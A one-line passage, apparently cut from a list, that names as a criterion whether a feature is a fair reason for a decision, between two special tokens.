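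- whether a feature is a fair reason for the decision.
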